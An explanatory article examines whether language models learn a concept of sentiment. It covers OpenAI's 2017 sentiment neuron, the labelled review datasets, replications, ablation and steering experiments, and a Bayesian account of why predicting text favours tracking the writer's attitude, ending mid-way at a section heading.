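# Sentiment as a Learned Concept in Language Models: What Counts as Discovering It, and How to Test the Claim

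## Sentiment, language models and the question at issue

Sentiment, or polarity, is how favourable or unfavourable a text is towards the thing it describes. A review that recommends a kettle has positive sentiment, and one that warns buyers off it has negative sentiment. *Thumbs up?* (Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan, 2002), an early attempt to sort film reviews by sentiment automatically, defined it as the "overall opinion towards the subject matter". For years afterwards, most such programs learned from examples that people had marked as positive or negative. Then OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) described a network that had learned only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and stated that this had "resulted in discovering the concept of sentiment". Judging this kind of claim requires knowing what such a network computes and what people measure when they label a text's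 sentiment.

### What a language model computes

A language model is a program that gives a probability to every possible next piece of a text. The pieces may be single characters, as in OpenAI's 2017 network, or tokens, which are words and fragments of words. After "The soup was cold and the waiter was", a good model gives "rude" a higher probability than "purple". To train the model, engineers run it over a very large body of text, compare its predictions with the pieces that actually came next, and adjust its internal settings (its weights) to make those pieces more probable. This procedure does not label texts as favourable or unfavourable.

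The network computes long lists of numbers between its input text and its output probabilities. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) describes how current models use one table to turn each token into a list of numbers, a stack of layers to transform those lists, and a second table to turn the result back into tokens. The numbers at any one stage are the activation. It is convenient to treat them as a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per number. The activation in OpenAI's network had 4,096 dimensions. It changes with every text, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

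A unit, or neuron, is one coordinate of the activation vector. A direction is a line through the activation space, and it can be at an angle to every coordinate axis. Projecting an activation onto a direction gives one number, which measures how far along the line the activation lies.

Take a toy network with three units and the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. To project an activation onto it, multiply the matching coordinates and add up. For the activation (3, 2, −1) that is 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = 1.0. Here are four invented reviews:

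| Review | Activation | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | (3, 2, −1) | 1.0 |
| Favourable | (−1, 5, 2) | 1.0 |
| Unfavourable | (1, 5, −2) | −1.0 |
| Unfavourable | (−3, 2, 1) | −1.0 |

No single unit separates the favourable reviews from the unfavourable ones. The first unit has the values 3 and −1 on the favourable pair and 1 and −3 on the unfavourable pair, so no cut-off puts the two pairs on opposite sides. The other two units also fail, but the projection separates the pairs. A unit is a direction that runs along one coordinate, such as (0, 1, 0), so a claim to have found a sentiment *neuron* is narrower than a claim to have found a sentiment *direction*. Kozlowski and colleagues note that the features of deep networks rarely line up with individual neurons. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, therefore looked for a direction,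 and they call the projection onto it the "sentiment activation".

One way to find a direction is to train a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as its input and predicts a label that people assigned. A common choice is logistic regression. It learns a weight for each unit, forms the weighted sum, and squeezes the result into a probability:

$$p(\text{positive}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot a}}$$

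Here $a$ is the activation and $w$ is the list of weights. With the toy direction as $w$, the probe gives the favourable reviews a probability of 0.73 and the unfavourable ones 0.27. The learned weights, scaled to length 1, are also a direction. The network under study stays frozen, and only the probe learns from the labels. If a probe predicts a property well on new texts, the property is decodable from the activations, whether or not the network uses it.

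The embedding table at a language model's input contains one static vector for each word or token. A static vector is a fixed list of numbers that a program derives from the words that appear near a given word across many texts, and it is the same in every context. "Love" therefore has the same vector in "I love this movie" and "This is a love story". Pang and colleagues used these two sentences to show that the same word can express a judgment or merely name a genre.

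Static vectors are known to have trouble with sentiment because opposites often appear in similar contexts. Almost any sentence with "wonderful" in it still reads naturally with "terrible". *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) makes this point about antonyms in general. *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis* (Maas, Daly and colleagues, 2011) criticises vectors learned without labels for putting "wonderful" close to "amazing" but missing that both are the opposite of "terrible" and "awful". Its own results suggest the problem is smaller, since a classifier trained on such vectors to sort film reviews was right 87.3% of the time with vectors learned without labels and 87.4% with vectors that had sentiment labels built in.

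### Whose sentiment the labels record

To check whether a network tracks sentiment, researchers need texts already labeled for sentiment. They often use two collections of film reviews, which were labeled in different ways.

Maas and colleagues built the IMDB set from 50,000 reviews on the Internet Movie Database. The label comes from the reviewer's own score out of ten. A score of 4 or less counts as negative and 7 or more as positive, and they left out reviews with scores in between. They took at most 30 reviews of any one film, and no film appears in both the training half and the test half. They took this precaution because in an older set of 2,000 reviews, 1,299 shared their film with at least one other review, so a classifier could score well by learning that a certain character's name goes with bad reviews.

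The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) starts from 10,662 snippets of Rotten Tomatoes reviews, most of them a single sentence. Each snippet came with a label that reflected the writer's verdict in the full review. Socher and colleagues collected new labels from readers. They used a parser to break the snippets into 11,855 sentences and 215,154 distinct phrases, and three paid annotators rated every phrase on a 25-position slider from very negative to very positive. The annotators saw the phrases in random order, without the surrounding review. They rated most of the short phrases neutral.

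In the supplement to their paper, Socher and colleagues explain why the old labels were inadequate. One reviewer called a film "empty and unsatisfying, like swallowing a Communion wafer without the wine" but gave it three stars out of five. The website counted that as a recommendation, so the snippet entered the older data as positive, though hardly any reader would call it that. The IMDB rule would probably have excluded the review, since three out of five is six out of ten. The old labels also put "Light, cute and forgettable" in the same class as a snippet calling a film one of the greatest family adventures ever. Readers rated the first 0.6 and the second 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1.

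A sentiment label can record at least three things: what the writer thought of the film, the rating the writer gave it, or what another reader takes the words to mean. Tigges and colleagues describe both SST and IMDB as human-annotated, which is true, but IMDB's labels come from the writers' own ratings and SST's come from readers.

The best measurements of the gap between writer and reader concern emotions, which are finer-grained than sentiment. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 123 social media users upload their own posts and mark the emotions they had expressed, then had six strangers mark each post. Agreement between writers and strangers, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. In *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) ran a similar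 comparison on 1,440 posts and also compared the readers with one another. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. Two readers matched each other at .57 on average, while a reader matched the author at only .47. For joy the gap was wider, .82 against .58. Agreement among annotators therefore does not prove that they have recovered what the author meant.

These figures probably overstate the problem for sentiment, because choosing among several emotions is harder than telling praise from complaint, and many of the posts relied on a picture. When Bagdon and colleagues asked readers to reconstruct how the writer had judged the event behind the post, its pleasantness was among the things they judged most accurately. Still, a probe trained on IMDB labels learns to predict writers' own scores, while one trained on SST learns to predict other people's impressions.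 This difference doesn't matter for a plainly positive review, but it does for the Communion wafer example.

A text's sentiment is also distinct from the feeling it produces in its reader. A warm review of a harrowing war documentary may leave its readers miserable, but its sentiment is still positive. *EmoBank* (2022), a collection of texts with emotion ratings, used separate instructions for the emotion the writer expresses and the emotion the text would evoke in an average reader.

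### Good and bad in the meaning of words

Long before language models, psychologists had found that a surprisingly large share of what people report about the meanings of words concerns goodness and badness. Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum (1957) introduced the semantic differential in *The Measurement of Meaning*. In their first large study, 100 students judged 20 concepts, among them LADY, BOULDER, SIN and TORNADO, on 50 scales. Each scale had seven steps between two opposite adjectives, such as rough and smooth or fair and unfair. They correlated every scale with every other, then used factor analysis, a technique that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlations.

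The first dimension was evaluation, and the scales good–bad, beautiful–ugly, kind–cruel and honest–dishonest lay almost entirely along it. Evaluation accounted for 34% of the total variation in the judgements and 69% of the variation that the extracted factors explained together. Potency (strong–weak, large–small) accounted for 8% of the total and activity (fast–slow, active–passive) for 6%.

The 69% figure may be inflated by the choice of scales, as Osgood and his colleagues themselves pointed out. They had picked their scales from the adjectives that students produced most often, and nearly half of the 50 most common were evaluative. Including many scales about goodness will produce a large goodness factor. They therefore drew the scales for a later study from Roget's Thesaurus, and in other studies they varied the people, the concepts and the method. Evaluation still came first wherever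 the sample of concepts was broad, accounting for roughly half to three-quarters of the explainable variation. Its exact share is therefore uncertain, but its rank as the largest factor seems reliable. About half of the total variation in the first study remained unexplained, so the results don't show that meaning is mostly a matter of good and bad.

*Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) explains that evaluation in this sense corresponds to what later theories of emotion call valence, the dimension from pleasant to unpleasant. Language models capture much of this dimension in their input embeddings, the static vectors they hold for words before any layer processes them. Kozlowski and colleagues took 28 scales like Osgood's and built a direction for each by averaging the differences between the vectors of ten antonym pairs. They projected 301 words onto these directions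 in the input embeddings of Google's Gemma 3 models. The projections correlated with people's ratings at between 0.3 and 0.7, and three dimensions much like Osgood's accounted for 40 to 55% of the variation. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, used 171 emotion words to compare the input embeddings of Google's Gemma 2 27B with a later layer. The correlation with human ratings of valence was 0.48 in the input embeddings and 0.72 two-thirds of the way through the layers.

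The network therefore represents much of the pleasantness of words before it combines any of them. But a word's pleasantness, or valence, can differ from the sentiment of the text it appears in. For example, "murder" is an unpleasant word, but it appears in glowing reviews of detective novels.

### Two sentences

Pang and colleagues asked two graduate students to list words that should show whether a film review is positive or negative. A program that only counted those words classified 58% of reviews correctly with one list and 64% with the other, where guessing would give 50%. A third list, which the researchers chose after looking at the data, reached 69%. It had seven positive items (love, wonderful, best, great, superb, still, beautiful) and seven negative ones (bad, worst, stupid, waste, boring, the question mark and the exclamation mark). When they let a program learn from labelled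 reviews how much weight to give each of about 16,000 words, accuracy rose to about 83%. Maas and colleagues got 88% on the IMDB set with a classifier of this kind, which ignores word order.

The 88% figure makes it harder to show that a network has learned a concept of sentiment. A unit that only kept a weighted count of words would rise on most favourable reviews and fall on most unfavourable ones, so a chart of its values would look much like a chart of sentiment. The count fails on a minority of texts. Pang and colleagues found many reviews that praise the plot and the cast at length before saying that the film does not work, and others that repeatedly criticise a film the writer then admits to having loved.

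The same thing can happen within a single sentence:

- With a superb cast and a great script, this should have been wonderful.
- I expected a stupid, boring waste of an evening, and I was wrong.

By the fourteen-item list, the first sentence has three positive items and no negative ones, and the second has three negative items and no positive ones. Yet any reader of English takes the first as a complaint and the second as a recommendation. A more sophisticated count might get the first sentence right by treating "should" as negative, so two examples cannot settle the matter, and a serious test needs many carefully built ones. Counting words and understanding sentiment give the same answer on an ordinary positive or negative review, but opposite answers on these two sentences. Sentences like these can therefore help test whether a unit or direction inside a language model that rises and falls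 with the sentiment of reviews is tracking the sentiment itself or a tally of words.

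## The sentiment neuron of 2017 and the dispute over it

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) suspected that networks trained without labels had done badly at sentiment analysis because they were too small and had learned from the wrong text. Skip-thought vectors, a well-known method at the time, came from a network trained on novels, which have little in common with reviews of consumer goods. Radford and colleagues therefore trained a large network on reviews. They also made its task as low-level as possible, predicting one character at a time, because it was unclear whether a network would learn anything as abstract as an opinion from such a task.

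### One unit among 4,096

The training text consisted of 82 million Amazon reviews from May 1996 to July 2014, about 38 billion bytes, where each character of plain English text is one byte. The network went through it once, which took a month on four graphics processors. By the end, its prediction loss averaged 1.12 bits per byte, equivalent to a geometric mean probability of about 46% for the correct next byte.

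The network is recurrent: it processes one byte at a time and carries a list of numbers forward from each byte to the next. Its type is a multiplicative LSTM (long short-term memory). Each of its 4,096 units has a stored value, the cell state, and updates it at every byte:

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,u_t$$

Here $c_{t-1}$ is the unit's value before the current byte and $u_t$ is a proposed addition. The gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current byte and all the units' outputs at the previous byte. When $f_t$ is near 1 and $i_t$ is near 0, the unit keeps its value, possibly for hundreds of bytes. When $f_t$ is near 0, the old value disappears. Each unit has its own gates, and Radford and colleagues thought this might be why sentiment lined up with a single unit instead of a direction that combines many units. They left this question open,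 as well as why prediction should produce a sentiment unit at all, though they guessed that knowing a review's sentiment helps to predict the rest of it.

To classify a text, they ran the frozen network over it, took the 4,096 cell values after the last byte, squeezed each into the range from −1 to 1, and fitted a logistic regression to them. With so many inputs and few labelled texts, an ordinary fit picks up accidents of the sample. They therefore added an L1 penalty, which means that the fit minimises

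$$\text{prediction loss} + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

where $w_j$ is the weight on unit $j$ and $\lambda$ sets how much weights cost. Under this penalty most weights end up at exactly zero. OpenAI recounted that the classifier used surprisingly few units, and that a closer look turned up one that predicted sentiment by itself. Chada (2017), in *Sentiment Neuron*, repeated the exercise with the released network and a set of Yelp reviews, and found one weight far larger than the rest, on unit 2388.

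This way of finding a unit can miss others that also carry information about sentiment. Suppose unit A is at 1 on favourable texts and −1 on unfavourable ones, while unit B is at 0.5 and −0.5 on the same texts. To give favourable texts a score of 2, the classifier needs a weight of 2 on A or a weight of 4 on B. The penalty for using A is half as large, so the fit puts all the weight on A and none on B, although B carries exactly the same information. One large weight among thousands of zeros is therefore good evidence that its unit carries information about sentiment, but very little evidence that the other units don't.

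### How well it predicted

Using all 4,096 units, the classifier correctly labelled 91.8% of SST's sentences as positive or negative. The previous best, an ensemble of 30 models, had reached 90.2%. According to OpenAI, the classifier needed only 11 labelled sentences to match a convolutional network trained on all 6,920, and 232 to match the ensemble. On SST's harder task of sorting sentences into five grades, it scored 52.9%, just short of the record of 53.6%.

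Radford and colleagues reported the single unit's accuracy on only one dataset, IMDB. A cut-off on the unit's final value classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for the full set of units, a difference of 145 of the 25,000 test reviews. A chart of the unit's final values had two humps, one for the negative reviews and one for the positive. Radford and colleagues concluded that a single number held "almost all information the model retains that is relevant to sentiment analysis".

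The network did best on text like its training text. It clearly beat earlier methods on two other sets of short reviews, with 86.9% on MR (film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes) and 91.4% on CR (customer reviews of products, which almost certainly overlap with the training text). It had no such advantage elsewhere. On SUBJ, which tests telling subjective sentences from objective ones, it got 94.6%, against 95.5% for the best method. This need not count against a sentiment unit, since being opinionated is different from being favourable. The result on MPQA is harder to reconcile with one, because MPQA's labels record the polarity of opinions. There the network got 88.5%, against 93.3% for the best method and 89.3% for an improved version of skip-thought vectors. A network that had learned about favourable and unfavourable opinion in general should not have lost to one trained on novels, so this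 network seems to have learned largely about reviews.

Within reviews, though, the unit worked on subjects that are rare on Amazon. Chada classified Yelp reviews, many of them about restaurants, as positive whenever the unit's final value was above zero, and was right about 93.67% of the time. A classifier trained on all the units and the whole Yelp training set did about one point better. Chada describes the cut-off at zero as needing no supervision, which is true of the cut-off itself, but someone still needed labels to pick unit 2388 out of 4,096 and to learn which end of its range was positive.

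Both OpenAI and Chada also coloured each character of some reviews by the unit's value there. The value changed a lot at strong words such as "horrendous", and it also changed at the ends of sentences. In OpenAI's example, a reviewer complains that 99.8 percent of something "got lost in the film". The value fell after "lost", then fell further when the sentence ended, even though "in the film" is neutral. Chada saw the same large updates after full stops. The unit is therefore doing more than responding to single words, but a running count of positive and negative words that the network updates only at full stops would produce much the same pattern.

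The failures Chada reports are as informative as the successes. One review opened with sarcasm, which the unit scored as positive, then complained plainly, and closed by praising a different restaurant. The unit ended up positive, which matched the tone of the closing words but not the writer's opinion of the restaurant under review.

### Writing with the unit held fixed

A language model can also write text by repeatedly sampling the next character from its predicted probabilities and appending it. Radford and colleagues had the network write reviews while they held the sentiment unit at +1 or −1. This experiment, an early case of steering, provides evidence about what the unit does inside the network, which a classifier's accuracy does not.

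Radford and colleagues printed five samples for each setting. The positive ones include "Best hammock ever!" and a recommendation of some trousers. One of the negative ones calls a package "A waste of time and money." But three negative samples open with praise: "Great little item", "great product but no seller" and "Like the cover, Fits good". Radford and colleagues acknowledged that the negative samples sometimes contained positive sentences, and suggested that this was because the training text has over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

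That imbalance also weakens the positive half of the demonstration. A network trained mostly on positive reviews will write mostly positive reviews anyway, so five positive samples with the unit fixed at +1 mean little unless we know how many would have been positive without the change. The negative samples are better evidence because most of the training text is positive. The paper doesn't report how many samples were positive or negative when the unit was left alone, and neither people nor a machine rated the steered samples. The abstract's statement that fixing the unit "generates samples with the corresponding positive or negative sentiment" rests on ten printed texts.

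Chada's trials were just as informal. When Chada held the unit positive and began a review with "I can't", the network continued with "wait to try the other flavors". Other samples did not have the intended sentiment. Chada also held a different unit, number 801, at −1, and the network wrote "This is the greatest movie ever!" One sample is not enough to establish a second sentiment neuron, especially since many reviews are positive anyway, but it shows why a steering test needs to compare the unit with others.

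Two years later, Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) published a proper count in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*. They gave a network of the same design 1,000 real reviews from Amazon and 1,000 from Yelp as prompts, and had it write 20 new reviews for each. A separate classifier, about 96% accurate on real reviews, checked whether each new review had the same sentiment as its prompt. Fixing the unit at the desired value raised the match rate on Amazon from 63.2% to 70.7%. On Yelp the rate went from 71.0% to 70.1%, a difference smaller than the standard error of either figure. Eighty volunteers also rated fluency and tried to pick out the real reviews, but they did not rate sentiment.

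Fixing the unit has some effect, at least on product reviews, but it gives much weaker control than the "direct dial" of OpenAI's announcement. Adelani and colleagues based their network on Nvidia's code, so the original unit may have steered somewhat better or worse. Even a strong effect would leave open whether the network normally uses the unit this way. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) says of similar experiments on newer models that such effects demonstrate "behavioral sensitivity, not that the model normally relies on these directions". Holding a unit at an extreme value for a whole review puts the network in a state that ordinary text may never produce.

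### Does it happen again?

A single network could have developed such a unit by luck. An expanded version of *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, submitted to a 2018 conference, therefore describes a second network that differed from the first only in how its weights were parameterised. The second network's best unit, chosen on separate validation data, reached 92.42% on IMDB, almost the same as the first network's 92.30%.

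Nvidia then rebuilt the experiment in a public code repository, *sentiment discovery*. An early version of its documentation gives 91.27% on SST for a classifier using 107 units of the retrained network, and 86.71% for the best single unit. That unit, number 1285, had high values for unfavourable text instead of favourable text. Whether training produces a positive or a negative sentiment neuron appears to be a matter of chance, and doesn't affect how informative the unit is. *concept neurons*, a project at the University of Freiburg, reports replicating the result too, and found that single units can also indicate certain parts of speech.

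Puri, Kirby and colleagues at Nvidia cut the training time from a month to four hours by spreading the work over 128 processors (*Large Scale Language Modeling*, 2018). Classifiers on their converged 4,096-unit networks scored between 90.1% and 91.5% on SST and between 90.4% and 92.7% on IMDB. A network with 8,192 units reached 93.8% on SST. These scores are for all units together, so they support the claim about the network but not the narrower claim about a single neuron.

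Their failed runs are interesting too. With badly chosen learning rates, some networks never became good at predicting text, and sentiment was correspondingly hard to read from them:

| Bits per character (lower is better) | SST accuracy | IMDB accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.117 | 90.2% | 91.9% |
| 1.280 | 79.4% | 77.6% |
| 1.476 | 65.4% | 67.3% |

All three networks had the same size and the same training text. Whatever makes sentiment so easy to read comes with learning to predict, and is not simply there in any large network that processes reviews. (A badly trained network is presumably worse at representing everything, so the table cannot tell us whether sentiment in particular is what improves the predictions.)

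### Deleting the unit from the classifier

The main challenge came from Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*. They did not dispute that the unit exists: they found one strongly predictive unit in OpenAI's released network and another in a network they trained themselves. They asked whether a sentiment classifier needs it. Using OpenAI's network, they trained classifiers on all the units, on all but the sentiment unit, and on the sentiment unit alone:

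| Units given to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| The sentiment unit alone | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Donnelly and Roegiest concluded that the unit is unnecessary for good classification and in some cases harms it. The table supports the first claim but hardly supports the second. Deleting the unit raised accuracy on SST by 0.11 points, which is two sentences in a test set of about 1,800, and lowered it on the other three datasets by 0.51 to 0.66 points. Donnelly and Roegiest also deleted each of the 4,096 units in turn, and the most helpful deletion raised SST accuracy to 92.15%, but the best of that many attempts will nearly always show a small gain by luck.

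The last row is more damaging to the original paper. On IMDB, the unit alone does almost as well as the whole network, as Radford and colleagues found. On SST, for which they gave no single-unit figure, it makes 39% more errors than the whole network (11.48% against 8.24%). Nvidia's retrained network had an even larger gap on SST. The claim that the unit holds "almost all" of the sentiment information is fair for long film reviews but exaggerated for single sentences.

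Donnelly and Roegiest next drew 100 units at random, trained a classifier on them, and repeated this 1,000 times. Most of the classifiers beat the sentiment unit's 88.52% on SST, which was in the lower tail of their scores. The sentiment unit can't explain this, because a random 100 of the 4,096 units includes it only about 2.4% of the time. A lot of information about sentiment must therefore be spread across the other units.

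A hundred ordinary units can together predict sentiment better than the sentiment unit because combining them cancels much of their noise. Suppose each unit's value is the text's sentiment plus independent random noise, and the noise is ten times as large in each ordinary unit as in the sentiment unit. Averaging 100 ordinary units divides the noise by ten, the square root of 100, so the average is exactly as accurate as the sentiment unit. The noise in real units is not independent, and a trained classifier does better than a plain average, but the principle holds. The result also counts in the sentiment unit's favour, since it took about a hundred random units to match it.

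Sentiment may not be unusual in this respect. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) retrained grammatical-tagging classifiers on small selections of units. In BERT, a language model from Google, a classifier using 400 of the 9,984 units identified parts of speech with 96.48% accuracy, compared with 96.10% for one using all of them. A small set of units can be enough for a task even when other sets would also be enough.

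This distinction settles much of the dispute. If two units hold perfect copies of the same information, a classifier does equally well with both or with either one alone. Comparing one unit with all units, as in 92.30% against 92.88%, therefore tests only whether the unit is sufficient. Deleting the unit from the classifier tests whether it is the only one that holds the information. Read strictly, Radford and colleagues' claim that the unit contains nearly all the sentiment information is compatible with Donnelly and Roegiest's finding that the other units also contain plenty of it.

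Neither experiment measured how much the language model itself depends on the unit. Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the unit only from the list of numbers they gave to their classifier, after the network had processed the whole text with the unit in place. The gates of every unit depend on the outputs of all units at the previous byte, so the sentiment unit had influenced the other 4,095 throughout the text. Some of the information that remained after the deletion may therefore have come from the deleted unit.

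Testing whether the network uses the unit would require fixing it at zero, or at its average, while the network processes a review, and checking whether its next-character predictions get worse, especially where they depend on the writer's opinion. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) reports experiments of this kind on grammar. The researchers disabled units in 20 Italian language models, each with 1,300 units, and tested whether the models still got grammatical gender right over long distances when the nouns involved differed in gender. Disabling three units reduced accuracy to between 52% and 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A recurrent language model can therefore depend heavily on a few units. Neither Radford and colleagues nor Donnelly and Roegiest ran this kind of test on the sentiment neuron.

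### One word at the end

Radford and colleagues had noticed that their results were weaker on long documents than on sentences, and thought that the network might be relying mainly on the last few sentences. Donnelly and Roegiest tested the influence of the ending by adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test text, favourable or not. SST accuracy fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. With "Terrible" it fell to 72.16%. Accuracy on the long IMDB reviews was still 91.16% with one "Wonderful", but fell to 50.30% with ten. About half of the texts in SST and IMDB are positive, so a classifier that calls nearly everything positive would have an accuracy near 50%.

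They then tried averaging each unit's value over the whole text instead of using its final value. SST accuracy after the added "Wonderful" was then 89.13%. To see why averaging helps, suppose a unit stays at −0.5 for a complaint of 100 characters, then jumps to 0.9 for the ten characters of a space and "Wonderful". Its final value is 0.9, but its average is (−50 + 9) / 110, or about −0.37, which is still negative. Averaging lowers accuracy on short texts, giving 88.03% on the unaltered SST sentences against 91.76% for the final values. On IMDB it was slightly more accurate than the final values, at 92.82%.

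A human reader would not take a complaint that ends in "Wonderful" for a recommendation, and many would take it for sarcasm. If the network had learned a concept of the writer's overall verdict, one word should not have overturned it. But a plain tally of pleasant and unpleasant words should not collapse like this either, because it would give the last word no more weight than any other. The pattern fits a description that Radford and colleagues had themselves offered, a continually updated estimate of the *local* sentiment. Such an estimate is useful to a network trained only to predict the next character, since text that follows "Wonderful" is likely to be friendly whatever came before.

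These classifiers used all the units, and Donnelly and Roegiest did not report figures for the sentiment unit alone. The experiment shows that the final state of the network as a whole is easy to sway, and it would be surprising if the sentiment unit were an exception. Averaging did not remove all the errors. Between 30% and 40% of them were common to both methods, and the misclassified reviews that the two researchers examined tended to express their opinion indirectly. One, for example, describes a film as what you would get by putting Orwell, Kafka and George Lucas, among others, in a blender.

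### Which claims survive

The basic discovery has held up well. Several groups have found that networks trained only to predict reviews develop a single unit that indicates, with good accuracy, whether a review is favourable. The claim that this unit contains almost all the network's information about sentiment holds on IMDB but fails on SST. Sentiment is not located only in this unit, although many readers inferred that from the word "neuron". *Mechanisms of Artistic Creativity in Deep Learning Neural Networks* (2019), for example, describes the unit as "responsible for the decision about sentiment". In fact, a classifier that people added afterwards makes that decision, rather than the network itself, and the classifier can work without the unit.

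The evidence also supports a weaker version of the claim that the unit directly influences the text the network generates. The only systematic count found a moderate effect on Amazon reviews and none on Yelp reviews.

It is harder to say whether any of this deserves the phrase "the concept of sentiment". Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, treat the unit's value as a model of the writer's state of mind, and set Donnelly and Roegiest's results aside in a footnote as "unclear". This seems fair for the deletion experiment, since a unit can carry information about the writer even if other units carry it too. The added "Wonderful" is harder to set aside, because one stray word at the end should not reverse the unit's value if the unit tracks what the writer thinks of the product. If it does, the unit is closer to tracking how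 favourable the text is at that point, which is still a kind of sentiment but a more modest discovery than the one OpenAI announced.

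## Learning without labels, and why predicting text favours sentiment

The sentiment unit drew attention largely because the network had learned it, as Radford and colleagues put it, "in an unsupervised manner". People expect a program to be able to sort reviews by sentiment after it has been trained on thousands of sorted ones. But "unsupervised" can mean at least three things, and the 2017 work was unsupervised in only one sense.

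### What "unsupervised" can mean

In the weakest sense, a model discovers sentiment if it learns the concept without labels. The 2017 network qualifies, since its training loss depended only on how well it predicted the next byte.

A stronger sense also requires that nobody uses labels to find the feature after training. The 2017 work doesn't meet this requirement, because the researchers found the unit by fitting a classifier to labelled reviews.

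The strongest sense requires that no human choice steers the network towards the property of interest. Radford and colleagues chose their network's design by comparing how well smaller candidates modelled the text, not how well they classified it. But they wanted a good representation of sentiment, so they trained on a corpus "picked to have a similar distribution as our task of interest". Their result therefore shows that a sentiment unit can form when the training text consists of people's opinions. Such a corpus does not seem essential, since Tigges and colleagues later found a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, which were trained on much more varied text.

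One way to divide the credit for discovering sentiment between the network and the researchers is to count how much information the labels had to supply. Twelve yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one unit out of 4,096, because 2¹² = 4,096, and a thirteenth settles which end of its range is favourable. Thirteen bits is very little compared with what it takes to build a sentiment classifier. The researchers also could not have produced the result by searching through many units alone. If all 4,096 units were unrelated to sentiment, the best of them would score about 51% on IMDB's 25,000 test reviews by luck, but the actual unit scored 92.30%.

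The network formed the feature, then, and people recognised it as sentiment. OpenAI's phrase "discovering the concept of sentiment" runs these two achievements together.

### Why the writer's attitude helps to predict the next word

The usual argument for the guess that Radford and colleagues made, that sentiment helps prediction, treats the writer's attitude as a latent variable, a hidden fact about how the text came about that the text reveals only indirectly:

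1. A reviewer usually has an opinion before starting to write, and it affects the choice of words throughout.
2. The words so far are therefore evidence about the opinion.
3. The opinion also affects the words still to come.
4. A network that infers the opinion from the earlier words can give higher probabilities to the later ones.
5. Training adjusts the weights to raise those probabilities, so it favours weights that carry out this inference.

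The fifth step is only a tendency, because the network has limited capacity and using it for something else may improve its predictions more.

To see how much there is to gain, suppose that at certain points in a review the next word is always either "great" or "terrible". In favourable reviews it is "great" with probability 0.8, and in unfavourable ones with probability 0.2. Half of all reviews are favourable. A network that ignores sentiment can only give each word a probability of 0.5. Its uncertainty, measured by entropy, is

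$$-0.5\log_2 0.5 - 0.5\log_2 0.5 = 1 \text{ bit}$$

If the network knows that the review is favourable, the uncertainty falls to

$$-0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2 \approx 0.72 \text{ bits}$$

The figure is the same for an unfavourable review, so knowing the sentiment saves about 0.28 bits each time.

If a review has one such word in every hundred characters, the saving averages 0.0028 bits per character, or 0.25% of the 1.12 bits per character that the 2017 network needed. Spelling and grammar offer much larger savings, which may be why sentiment was so hard to read from Nvidia's badly trained networks.

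### Adding up the evidence

The network doesn't know the sentiment and has to infer it. Bayes' rule gives the best way to do so, and it takes a simple form when written in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that a review is favourable divided by the probability that it is not. If the words are independent of one another once the sentiment is fixed, then

$$\log_2\frac{P(\text{fav}\mid w_1,\dots,w_n)}{P(\text{unf}\mid w_1,\dots,w_n)} = \log_2\frac{P(\text{fav})}{P(\text{unf})} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{P(w_i\mid\text{fav})}{P(w_i\mid\text{unf})}$$

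Each word changes a running total by a fixed amount. In the example, the total starts at 0, every "great" adds log₂(0.8/0.2) = 2, and every "terrible" subtracts 2.

| "Great" minus "terrible" so far | Log-odds | Probability of a favourable review | Probability that the next word is "great" | Uncertainty about the next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 bits |
| 1 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.90 bits |
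| 2 | 4 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.79 bits |
| 3 | 6 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.74 bits |

After three words with the same sentiment, the network has most of the benefit it would get from being given the sentiment directly. It can store a single running total instead of the words themselves, because "great, terrible, great" gives the same total as one "great".

A unit in the 2017 network could keep this total exactly, because when the gate on its old value is at 1, it adds each new contribution to that value. If a direction in activation space carries the log-odds, a logistic probe is the right tool to read it, since the logistic function turns log-odds into a probability. The network could also store the total several times over, or in pieces, rather than in one unit or direction, and Donnelly and Roegiest found plenty of sentiment information outside the famous unit.

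Real reviewers also change their tone partway through, praising a laptop's screen and then complaining about its battery. The recent tone is more useful than the overall verdict for predicting the next few words, so the model predicts better if it gives older words less weight. Suppose the unit halves its total before adding each new word's contribution. However many times "terrible" appears, the total never falls below −4, and one "great" then brings it back to about 0 (half of −4, plus 2). This might explain why a single "Wonderful" at the end of a complaint could mislead Donnelly and Roegiest's classifier.

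### When inferring an attitude is the same as counting words

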